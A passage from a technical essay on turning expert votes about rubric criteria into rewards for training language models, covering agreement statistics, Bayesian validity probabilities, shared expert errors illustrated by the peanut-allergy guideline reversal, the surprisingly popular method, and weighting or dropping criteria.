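In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), university instructors graded student research proposals on 36 criteria and student peer reviews on 24. Raw agreement, weighted by how far apart the scores were, averaged 0.79 for proposals and 0.89 for reviews. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.20 for proposals and 0.13 for reviews, so reviews had higher raw agreement but lower alpha. On several criteria, more than 90% of the scores were identical. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), two model judges matched the majority of human experts at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

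Votes on correctness are skewed in the same way. Independent reviewers endorse about 94% of expert criteria, so two reviewers who voted at random at that rate would agree 89% of the time. If two real reviewers agreed on 90% of criteria, kappa would be only 0.11. A low kappa between reviewers is therefore a poor reason to distrust a rubric, and it makes more sense to report raw agreement together with the share of yes votes.

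### Why physicians disagree about HealthBench responses

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on the 34 criteria that recur across HealthBench conversations. Each of the 29,511 cases pairs one response with one criterion, and 94.1% of them had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they said yes 77% of the time, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

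The paper first divides the variation in the verdicts by source. Differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, account for 2.4%, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. It attributes the remaining 81.8% to how particular physicians read particular cases and to inconsistency. This probably overstates the noise, because the statistical model has no term for the response. When two physicians both fail a bad response and both pass a good one, the difference between the verdicts on the two responses is also counted in the remainder. A second analysis avoids this problem by treating disagreement as the outcome. The criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so a few badly worded criteria can't be responsible for most of it.

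Graders disagreed more often when a prompt lacked information than when the medicine was unsettled. Other physicians had tagged some of the prompts for uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They also disagreed more often on borderline responses than on clearly good or bad ones, though this is partly true by definition, because the paper measures quality with the same verdicts. The type of uncertainty and the quality of the response each explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

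Most of the other factors explained even less of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed reliably, HealthBench's topic labels did not change the unexplained part, and a model given the full text of a case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in a physician's own grading.

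These figures measure agreement on verdicts, not how many of the 34 criteria are correct. A developer who trusted the criteria with the highest agreement would favour C4, because anyone can see whether a response says to wait until age three. They would doubt C2, because physicians may differ over whether "mention it to your doctor" counts as advising a medical evaluation.

### From votes to a probability

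Votes on correctness can be turned into a validity probability, the probability that a criterion is right given the evidence. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of criteria are right. Each of $n$ experts votes correctly with probability $p$, which means endorsing a right criterion or rejecting a wrong one, and does so independently of the others. A right criterion then gets exactly $k$ endorsements with probability $\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and a wrong one with probability $\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k p^{n-k}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the votes change the odds:

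$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid k)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid k)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

If nine criteria in ten are right, the odds before any vote are 9 to 1. With $p=0.7$, each endorsement multiplies them by 7/3 and each refusal divides them by 7/3. Three endorsements out of five leave a net gain of one, so the odds become 21 to 1 and the validity probability is 0.955. Two endorsements give 0.79, and one gives 0.41. The result depends heavily on how accurate the experts are:

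| Endorsements out of 5 | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.7$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.991 | above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |

It may seem odd that a criterion rejected by three experts out of five is still probably right. The reason is that right criteria are so much more common. Out of 1,000 criteria, about 119 right ones and 31 wrong ones would get exactly two endorsements from experts with $p=0.7$. In the contested error, C4 therefore has a validity probability of 0.79 and C5 has 0.991. In the shared error the two numbers change places. (Turning these probabilities into weights is a separate step.)

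The formula uses only the margin of the vote, so 501 endorsements out of 1,001 give the same 0.955 as three out of five. But 1,001 independent experts who were each right 70% of the time would almost never split that evenly. Such a close vote would mean that the assumptions were wrong, so the 0.955 could not be relied on.

The value $p=0.7$ also doesn't match how reviewers behave. Experts with that value would reject 34% of all criteria, but reviewers of finished rubrics object to about 6%.

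### Experts of unequal accuracy

Real reviewers seem to endorse most of what they see, right or wrong. A 6% objection rate would fit experts who endorse 96% of right criteria and 75% of wrong ones, for example. One accuracy figure can't describe such a person, so the formula needs two. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give a vote rule of this kind. Let $s_k^+$ be the chance that expert $k$ endorses a right criterion and $s_k^-$ the chance that the same expert rejects a wrong one, and let $e_k$ be 1 for an endorsement and 0 for a refusal. Then

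$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_k\left[e_k\log\frac{s_k^+}{1-s_k^-}+(1-e_k)\log\frac{1-s_k^+}{s_k^-}\right]$$

An endorsement from a generous reviewer multiplies the odds that a criterion is valid by 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. Starting from odds of 9 to 1, the probability that the criterion is valid is 0.97 if all five reviewers endorse it, 0.79 if four do, and 0.33 if three do. A criterion that three of five generous reviewers endorse is therefore more likely wrong than right, whereas the simple formula with $p=0.7$ gave it a probability of 0.955. The 75% is a guess, because nobody has measured how often experts endorse wrong criteria. The finance analyst missed all three confirmed errors, which suggests that the rate can be high.

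The rule also allows for differences between experts. Suppose the fifth panellist is an allergist who endorses 96% of right criteria but only 20% of wrong ones about allergy. If four generous reviewers endorse C4 and the allergist refuses, the probability that C4 is valid is 0.55, compared with 0.79 if another generous reviewer had refused. One well-informed dissenter can make a criterion much more doubtful but will rarely be enough to rule it out. For the allergist's refusal to bring the probability below one half despite the four endorsements, they would have to reject fewer than about one in 24 right criteria, even if they rejected every wrong one.

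Chen and colleagues wrote the rule for model judges assessing whether graders can apply a criterion consistently. They note that consistency is necessary for expert endorsement but doesn't guarantee it. The algebra is Bayes' rule, so it works equally well for votes on whether a criterion is correct. They did not use the rule in their experiments, and present it as an extension for settings with enough expert labels to learn each judge's error rates. A rubric team could get such labels by mixing criteria with known errors with the real ones and counting how many errors each expert catches.

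### When experts make the same mistake

Both formulas multiply the votes together, which is valid only if the experts err independently. Experts in a field went to similar schools and follow the same guidelines, so they can make the same mistake, as with the advice in C4.

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanut before age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008, having found no convincing evidence that delaying foods like peanut beyond four to six months prevented allergy. The LEAP trial (Du Toit et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2015) then tested the question on 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. About half were to eat peanut regularly until age five and the rest to avoid it. At age five, 17.2% of the avoidance group were allergic to peanut, compared with 3.2% of the group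 that ate it. In 2017 a panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended giving peanut to such high-risk infants as early as four to six months, with allergy testing considered first.

Five American paediatricians voting on C4 in 2005 might well have endorsed it unanimously, but they would all have been repeating one committee's opinion. With $p=0.7$, the simple formula would still have given C4 a validity probability of 0.998.

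Even a modest amount of shared error makes unanimous agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose that on one criterion in five, all the experts repeat the same source, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they judge independently with $p=0.7$. Five endorsements out of five then multiply the odds that the criterion is right by 4.4, compared with 69 if the experts always judged independently. The chance that a unanimously endorsed criterion is wrong rises from 0.16% to 2.4%. Unanimity is even less informative in a larger panel. Fifty independent experts would almost never all agree, so if they do, they almost certainly relied on the same source, and their votes together count for no more than one.

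Studies of language models have measured this kind of overlap directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of judges from different model families had an average correlation of 0.39. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is equivalent to about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent votes, or 2.2 for these nine judges. Even methods that used the correct answers to set the judges' weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve. Five human experts with the same correlation would count as about two independent votes, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation for experts voting on criteria.

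Models can also agree because they follow the same outline. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading models score writing by two other models. When each judge devised its own rubric, their scores had an average correlation of about 0.24. When the judges shared only the names of five dimensions (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to about 0.62. The increase is about 62% of the higher figure, and the paper concludes that shared rubric structure accounts for that share of the judges' agreement. Part of that agreement is harmless, since judges who score different things have little reason to agree. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate.

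One of their examples looks much more like C4. The judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, and none mentioned that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When told to recall relevant facts before scoring, two judges lowered their scores to 6.5 and 3.7, while the third stayed at 9.9. The framing of a finished draft may similarly influence experts who vote on it, which is a reason to ask them what a good answer needs before they see the criteria.

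Judges can also share a way of reading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares models with human raters on scales where the meaning of a level depends on something outside the text, such as which population of learners wrote the essays. Every language-model judge differed from the human raters in the same direction. The paper lists literal reading, similar training and reluctance to give top scores as possible causes but can't separate them. Chen and colleagues found that agreement among model judges on a criterion correlated moderately with agreement with the reference labels in finance (0.56 and 0.59), where a model had supplied the labels. The correlation was only 0.13 for legal criteria, where people had supplied them.

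Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge can lower accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had a model judge coding work nine times and took majority votes. For the 19.8% of criteria on which a single verdict was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, because the paper used the same nine runs to select these criteria. Similarly, in the vote formula, $p/(1-p)$ is below 1 when $p$ is below one half, so each endorsement should lower the odds. An expert who is right 70% of the time overall may be wrong nearly every time on a question where the standard training was wrong.

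### Asking experts to predict each other's votes

A majority of experts can be wrong even when some experts know the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to detect this. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

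Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the real world, and 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People know roughly how common each answer would be in either case, but they don't know which case is real, so their predictions of the share who say yes fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share of 60% is below the average prediction, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

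In the shared error, four of the five experts endorse C4. Suppose each of the four predicts that 95% of colleagues will agree, while the dissenter, who knows how widespread the old advice is, predicts 85%. The average prediction is 93%, but actual support is only 80%, so the method rejects C4. Only two experts endorse C5, the correct advice to keep giving peanut. If those two each predict 35% support and the other three each predict 10%, the average prediction is 20%. Actual support is higher, at 40%, so the method keeps C5. A majority vote would wrongly keep C4 and reject C5. These predictions are invented, but they follow the pattern in the Philadelphia data, where people with the common answer expected nearly everyone to agree and people with the rarer answer expected to be outnumbered.

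Asking the experts how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of perfectly rational respondents say yes, with identical confidence on both. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right.

They tested the method on 490 items, which covered US state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices, and 80 images of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and the method had little opportunity to overturn the majority. It had the highest kappa in every study, including the one with dermatologists.

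The results for art show how shared knowledge can distort a vote. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognize a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% voted for it. An old guideline that every expert has learned would affect votes on a criterion in much the same way.

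The method makes a weaker assumption than majority voting. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, require only that each piece of evidence be more common when it points to the truth than when it doesn't. For a criterion, this means that more experts would endorse it if it were right than if it were wrong, even if most would endorse it either way. The experts must also know roughly how their colleagues would vote in each case. They must answer honestly too, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the original method assumes voters are not strategic. An expert who wanted to keep a favourite criterion could predict low support for it, which would make its actual support look surprisingly high.

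The method also requires that someone on the panel know the truth. If all five experts endorse C4, its support is 100% and predicted support can't exceed that, so the method would not have helped with a unanimous panel in 2005.

With a small panel, the method can reject correct criteria. If each of five experts has a 0.94 probability of endorsing a correct criterion, there is about a 27% chance that at least one won't. Support is then at most 80%, and the method would reject the criterion if the panel had predicted around 90%. Applied literally to five experts, the method could delete about a quarter of the correct criteria to catch a few wrong ones. Prelec and colleagues prove their guarantee for very large groups, and they describe the method's performance on small samples as good but imperfect.

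McCoy and Prelec's statistical version may suit rubrics better. It treats predictions as noisy and gives a probability instead of choosing between two answers, so one missing vote doesn't have to rule out a criterion. It can also estimate each person's expertise from their answers to several questions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to find a correct ranking from partial votes and predictions, which could help when most experts misjudge the relative importance of the criteria. Asking for a prediction about every possible order would be impractical, since even five criteria can be ordered in 120 ways.

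No published study seems to have tested the surprisingly popular method on rubric criteria. A test would ask each expert for one prediction per criterion in addition to their vote, which comes to 80 predictions for five experts and 16 criteria. The dermatology study is the closest evidence, but its doctors were diagnosing individual images, while a panel voting on C4 would be judging advice that all its members may have learned from the same guideline.

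## Weighting criteria by expert agreement

The simplest way to use a panel's votes is to multiply each criterion's points by the share of experts who endorse it. If $k_i$ of $n$ experts endorse criterion $i$, its points change from $w_i$ to $w_i k_i/n$. The reward is the points a response earns divided by the total of these reduced points, so a perfect response still scores 1.

In the peanut rubric, C1, C2 and C3 keep their 12 points under both voting patterns. With the contested error, C4 drops from 5 points to 2 and C5 from 3 to 2.4, for a total of 16.4. Response A scores 14.4/16.4 and B scores 14.0/16.4, so A leads by 0.024, whereas the plain sum put B ahead by 0.10. With the shared error, C4 keeps 4 points and C5 only 1.2. A scores 13.2/17.2 and B scores 16.0/17.2, so B's lead grows to 0.163, and weighting by votes gives the policy a worse reward than the plain sum does.

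Before the division, this weighted sum is the average of the scores the five experts would give if each used only the criteria they endorse. This average is a sensible compromise when experts differ in taste or priorities, but it is less sensible when they disagree about a fact, because incorrect criteria still count toward the score.

How much credit a wrong criterion keeps depends on how often experts endorse it. The generous reviewers from the discussion of unequal accuracy endorse 96% of right criteria and, by assumption, 75% of wrong ones. On average, right criteria therefore keep 96% of their points and wrong ones keep 75%, so damage relative to the correct signal falls by only 22%. A larger panel makes each weight less noisy but does not change these averages. No published study seems to have trained a policy on points weighted by human endorsements, so the case for or against the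 rule rests on arithmetic and on evidence from related problems.

### What the weight should be

Suppose that meeting a criterion improves a response by $v$ if the criterion is right and does harm $d$ if it is wrong. With $q$ for the validity probability, the expected value of meeting it is

$$vq-d(1-q)$$

If the values of separate criteria add up, the expected quality of a response is the sum of the expected values of the criteria it meets, so each criterion's expected value is its natural weight. This holds even when errors in different criteria tend to occur together, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

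For an irrelevant error, $d=0$ and the weight is $vq$. For a reversed error that does as much harm as the right criterion would do good, $d=v$ and the weight is $v(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is below one half. In general, the weight is zero at $q=d/(v+d)$. If a wrong drug dose would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the weight is zero at $q=0.9$, so a criterion would deserve no points if all we knew about it was that nine in ten expert criteria are right.

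The table compares the vote share with both weights, as fractions of $v$. It assumes that 90% of criteria are right and that experts err independently. One kind of panel has experts who vote correctly 70% of the time, whether the criterion is right or wrong, and the other has the generous reviewers.

| Endorsements out of 5 | Vote share | $q$, 70% accurate | $2q-1$, 70% accurate | $q$, generous | $2q-1$, generous |
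|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.89 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.17 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.12 | −0.77 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The vote share differs from the right weight in both cases. For the 70% panel, it is too low when the vote is split, since a criterion with two endorsements is still probably right. For generous reviewers, it is too high, since a criterion with three endorsements keeps 60% of its points even though it is more likely wrong than right. The share depends only on the tally, but the right weight also depends on how common wrong criteria are, how often experts catch them, and how much harm they do.

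If the assumptions about the generous reviewers hold, weights of $v(2q-1)$ leave wrong criteria with 27% of their points on average and right ones with 86%. This reduces damage relative to the correct signal by about 69%, compared with 22% when weighting by vote share. The next table shows A's lead over B on the peanut rubric, where the assumptions fail. The lead would be 0.53 if C4 carried its correct −5 points.

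| Weight on each criterion | Contested error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Author's points, votes ignored | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| One point each, votes ignored | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Points × vote share | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| $v(2q-1)$, 70% accurate | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| $v(2q-1)$, generous | +0.48 | −0.39 |

With generous reviewers, the expected-value weight nearly recovers the correct lead under the contested error, because three refusals from people who rarely refuse are strong evidence against C4. Under the shared error, the same reasoning gives a negative weight to C5, the correct advice to keep giving peanut. Setting negative weights to zero moderates both results, to +0.14 and −0.21. Giving the votes more weight increases both the gain when the majority is right and the loss when experts share a mistake. The formula for $q$ assumes that experts do not share mistakes.

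*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also multiplies a criterion's points by a probability, in this case the probability that the response meets the criterion. This corrects for judge error but not for wrong criteria, so a reward could use both probabilities.

### Log-odds weights answer a different question

Voting theory has a well-known formula for weighting people by accuracy, and it is tempting to apply it to criteria. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If both options are equally likely beforehand and the members judge independently, the group is most often right when a member who is correct with probability $p$ gets a vote proportional to

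$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Nitzan and Paroush had published the same result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The logarithm appears because each independent piece of evidence about a fact multiplies the odds that the fact is true, and multiplying numbers adds their logarithms.

Shapley and Grofman's example is a panel of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better members alone. Log-odds weights give each of the better members about 5.4 times the vote of each of the others and raise the panel's accuracy to 92.7%. The two better members then decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

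The formula suits combining five experts' votes on whether C4 is correct, because they are all judging the same fact. The validity probability already adds up log-odds in this way. The formula does not suit combining five criteria into one reward, because the criteria cover separate parts of a good answer. Warning about whole nuts, for example, is not evidence that a response also mentions the risk from eczema. Log-odds weights would also ignore importance. A one-point criterion with a validity probability of 0.999 would get a weight of 6.9, while a critical ten-point criterion at 0.95 would get only 2.9. Under $v(2q-1)$, their weights are about 1 and 9.

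*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, can combine several judges' votes on a response for each criterion, by simple or weighted majority, before combining the criteria in a weighted sum. The same two steps also work when experts vote on whether the criteria themselves are valid. The experts' votes on each criterion are combined into a probability that it is valid, and the criteria's expected values are then added up.

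Weights also need less precision in a vote than in a sum. A vote depends only on which side has more weight, so many different sets of weights give identical decisions. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1983) lists only seven relevant decision rules for a panel of five, so rough estimates of accuracy are often good enough to pick the best one. When criteria are summed into a reward, any change to a weight can change the gap between two responses.

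### The case for equal weights

Weights are hard to estimate, so it may be better not to estimate them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes the classic argument for this. Dawes used three measures (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) to predict how faculty would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. When regression weights were tested on students not used to fit them, the predictions correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings. Weighting the three standardized measures equally raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, though that comparison covers just 23 students.

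Regression does worse here because it fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real relationships. Dawes cites simulations in which regression needed 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new data. Economists have often had the same problem when combining forecasts, where weights estimated from past accuracy do worse than a plain average.

A panel of two to five experts provides far fewer observations per criterion than that. Suppose each expert independently endorses 94% of right criteria. With two experts, 11% of right criteria lose half their points by chance. With five, 23% lose a fifth of their points and another 3% lose more. Dawes's threshold is for regression and doesn't transfer exactly, but weighting by vote share has the same weakness because it estimates a separate weight for each criterion from a few votes.

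Dawes's argument for equal weights requires knowing whether each measure should raise or lower the score, and he credits experts with this knowledge. He describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. He concludes that people are better at choosing what to look for than at combining it. This supports asking experts for criteria and being sceptical of the points they assign, but it does not protect against a reversed criterion, whose direction the expert got wrong. In the peanut rubric, giving each criterion one point ties A and B only because C4 and C5 then cancel.

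Equal weights can also fail when every criterion is right. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give the example of a response that names the wrong capital of France but outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. To find better weights, they had GPT-4.1 compare every pair of criteria twice, once in each order. If the same criterion won both times, they set the ratio of its weight to the other's at a fixed number above 1, and otherwise at 1. With $\mathbf{A}$ for the table of ratios, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ solve

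$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w}=\lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the table's largest eigenvalue. These weights reproduce every ratio exactly when the comparisons are consistent and strike a compromise when they are not. If the inconsistency was too large, the model compared the pairs again.

On six benchmarks of paired responses, these weights picked the preferred response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. When GPT-4.1 assigned numbers directly, the gain never exceeded 0.8 points, and on two benchmarks the result was worse than with equal weights. Coarse importance levels like those of Gunjal and colleagues beat the direct numbers on five of the six benchmarks. Three small policies trained with GRPO using the weights from pairwise comparison also had length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 that were 2.7 to 4.5 points higher than those of the same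 policies trained with equal weights.

Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio separately for each benchmark, which may overstate how well their method works. A model supplied all the weights, and they warn that such a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields like healthcare. Experts could make the comparisons instead, but a rubric of 16 criteria has 120 pairs to compare. The weights are always positive, so the method could rank C4 as the most important criterion but could never turn it into a penalty.

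Better weights don't always change the scores much. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each part of a thesis. The supervisors' average weights differed from an automated grader's default weights by a mean of 4.3 percentage points per criterion, and by as much as 16. On 80 theses, the best of four sets of supervisor weights reduced the grader's average deviation from the human grades only from 11.18% to 10.85%, which could easily be chance. Two supervisors grading the same thesis differed by 4.44%. The grader's remaining errors probably came from how it read the theses. Training with GRPO may be more sensitive to weights than these results suggest. A thesis that is good on most criteria scores well under most weights, but GRPO subtracts the average score of the responses to a prompt and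 learns only from how their scores differ.

When a panel has only two or three experts and their error rates are unknown, it is probably better to leave their votes out of the reward and use points with a few coarse levels, because one expert's refusal is too noisy to justify halving a criterion's weight. If the criteria are of similar importance, one point each is enough. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* studies the corresponding question for voters, which is when equal votes are the best possible rule. Shapley and Grofman give an example with accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, where log-odds weights lead to the same decisions as a simple majority.

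Weighting by agreement is easier to justify when the same four or five experts vote on hundreds of criteria. The formula for $q$ uses only the proportion of correct criteria and two error rates per expert, and the team can estimate these from all the votes together, particularly if it mixes in criteria with known errors. This largely avoids the estimation problem that Dawes describes, but it does not help with mistakes that the experts share.

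### The points are uncertain too

Multiplying points by a vote share assumes that the points were about right to begin with. For 48 rubrics, Aich and colleagues could compare the points with their simulated panel's view of what was essential. The average rank correlation was only 0.195, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. These 48 include the 10 rubrics already mentioned, in which the correlation was negative.

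Five yes-or-no votes produce many ties, so any ranking based on them is rough, and the panellists were not people. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to treat the difference between 3 and 5 points as precise. Wrong points are also hard to spot by reading. When the team moved points from essential criteria to inessential ones and kept the wording the same, 16 of its 17 measures of rubric quality did not change.

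The small success in the peanut example depends on these uncertain numbers. With the contested error, A leads because C5's 3 points at 80% support (2.4) outweigh C4's 5 points at 40% (2.0). If the author had assigned 2 points to C5 instead of 3, it would count for 1.6, and B would lead by 0.026 with the same votes.

### Knowledge that few experts have

Weighting by agreement reduces the weight of correct criteria most when few experts know about them. Suppose a new trial supports a criterion, but only one panellist in five has read the trial. If the other four endorse unfamiliar advice half the time, average support is 60%, and the correct criterion loses 40% of its points. Criteria based on textbook advice lose almost nothing. In the shared error example, C5 loses 60% of its points.

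A capable policy may also have the most to learn from these criteria, because it probably meets the widely known ones already. Once every response meets C1, C2 and C3 in the peanut rubric, only C4 and C5 still vary. C5 holds 38% of the varying points under the plain sum but only 23% after weighting by the shared-error votes. If only C5 varied, reducing its points would have no effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the reduction.

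One remedy is to give specialists more weight on criteria in their own field, as in Shapley and Grofman's panel, but this requires knowing who is more accurate on what. A simpler remedy is to let experts abstain. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user decides whether to skip that criterion or count it as zero. With endorsements, skipping an abstention means dividing by the number of experts who voted. If the three experts who withheld their votes from C5 had abstained because they didn't know the evidence, C5 would keep all 3 points, and B's lead under the shared error would shrink from 0.163 to 0.053. However, a criterion can then keep full points with only one or two votes. Abstention also doesn't help with C4, because the four experts who endorse the old advice think they know the answer and have no reason to abstain.

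## Dropping criteria with little agreement

A team can delete every criterion that too few experts endorse, instead of reducing its points. Under a majority rule with five experts, a criterion keeps its full points if at least three endorse it and is deleted otherwise.

In the contested error, C4 gets two votes, so the majority rule deletes it. Response A earns all 15 remaining points and B earns 12, so A leads by 0.20, compared with 0.024 under vote-share weighting. In the shared error, the rule deletes C5, the correct advice to keep giving peanut, and keeps C4. A then earns 12 of 17 points and B earns all 17, so B leads by 0.294, compared with 0.163 under vote-share weighting and 0.10 under the plain sum.

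### When a criterion is worth keeping

Suppose again that meeting a criterion improves a response by $v$ if the criterion is right and does harm $d$ if it is wrong, and let $q$ be its validity probability. If keeping the criterion teaches the policy to meet it, and dropping it leaves the policy unchanged, then keeping it gains $vq-d(1-q)$ on average. This is positive when

$$q>\frac{d}{v+d}$$

The break-even point is 0.5 when a wrong criterion does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.75 when it does three times as much harm.

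The formula assumes that the policy can meet this criterion without giving up another. When criteria compete, a doubtful one with full points can outweigh a better one. It then makes more sense to give the criterion either full points or zero, whichever is closer to its expected value. If the harm and benefit are equal, the expected value is $v(2q-1)$. This reaches $v/2$, halfway between zero and full points, at $q=0.75$, so the cutoff should be higher than 0.5.

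Someone who knew the probabilities and cared only about expected quality would weight each criterion by its expected value instead of using a cutoff. If an invalid criterion does as much harm as a valid one does good, criteria with validity probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are worth $0.02v$ and $0.98v$, but a cutoff of 0.5 gives both the full weight $v$. It also gives zero weight to a criterion at 0.10, which is worth $-0.80v$ and should count as a penalty.

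In practice, nobody knows the probabilities. Three endorsements out of five can mean that a criterion is very likely right or that it is probably wrong, depending on how often the experts endorse wrong criteria. A team with so little information may reasonably give the criterion zero weight rather than a precise weight that could have the wrong sign.

Another reason to drop a criterion is that it could cause severe harm if it is wrong. In an expected-value calculation, many small improvements can outweigh one dangerous habit, such as recommending a toxic dose, and a developer may refuse that trade. Dropping a wrong criterion also works when it is the only one whose scores still vary within a response group, whereas giving it a small weight does not.

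### What a majority vote removes

Consider 1,000 criteria, of which 100 are wrong, and five independent experts who each vote correctly 70% of the time. A majority of them is right about any one criterion with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.837$$

The majority rule therefore removes about 84 of the 100 wrong criteria and 147 of the 900 right ones. The share of wrong criteria in the rubrics falls from 10% to about 2%, but nearly two thirds of the removed criteria were right. The experts are equally accurate on both kinds of criterion, but there are nine times as many right ones for them to reject by mistake.

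The results are very different with other cutoffs, or with the same cutoffs and the generous reviewers, who endorse 96% of right criteria and 75% of wrong ones.

| Endorsements needed to stay | Wrong removed, 70% accurate | Right removed, 70% accurate | Wrong removed, generous | Right removed, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 53 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 147 | 10 | 1 |
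| 4 | 97 | 425 | 37 | 13 |
| 5 | 100 | 749 | 76 | 166 |

For the 70% panel, the majority rule beats having no filter if a wrong criterion does at least 1.75 times as much harm as a right one does good. But requiring only two endorsements works better than a majority until the harm reaches nearly four times the benefit, because raising the cutoff from two to three removes 119 more right criteria and only 31 more wrong ones. A majority rule is far too lenient for the generous reviewers, since it keeps 90 of the 100 wrong criteria. They need a cutoff of four when harm equals benefit, and unanimity when the harm is about four times the benefit.

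The tradeoff gets worse when fewer criteria are wrong. If only 25 of the 1,000 criteria are wrong, a majority vote of the 70% panel removes 21 wrong criteria and 159 right ones. That error rate is close to the rate at which Kaul and Khurshid found criteria contradicting guidelines.

Now suppose that 100 criteria are wrong and all five experts mistakenly support 50 of them. Those 50 are kept, along with about eight of the other 50, so about 58 wrong criteria remain. The panel still rejects 147 correct criteria, which now make up 78% of everything it removes. Even a cutoff that required unanimous support wouldn't remove the 50 wrong criteria that all the experts support.

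### Disagreement without an error

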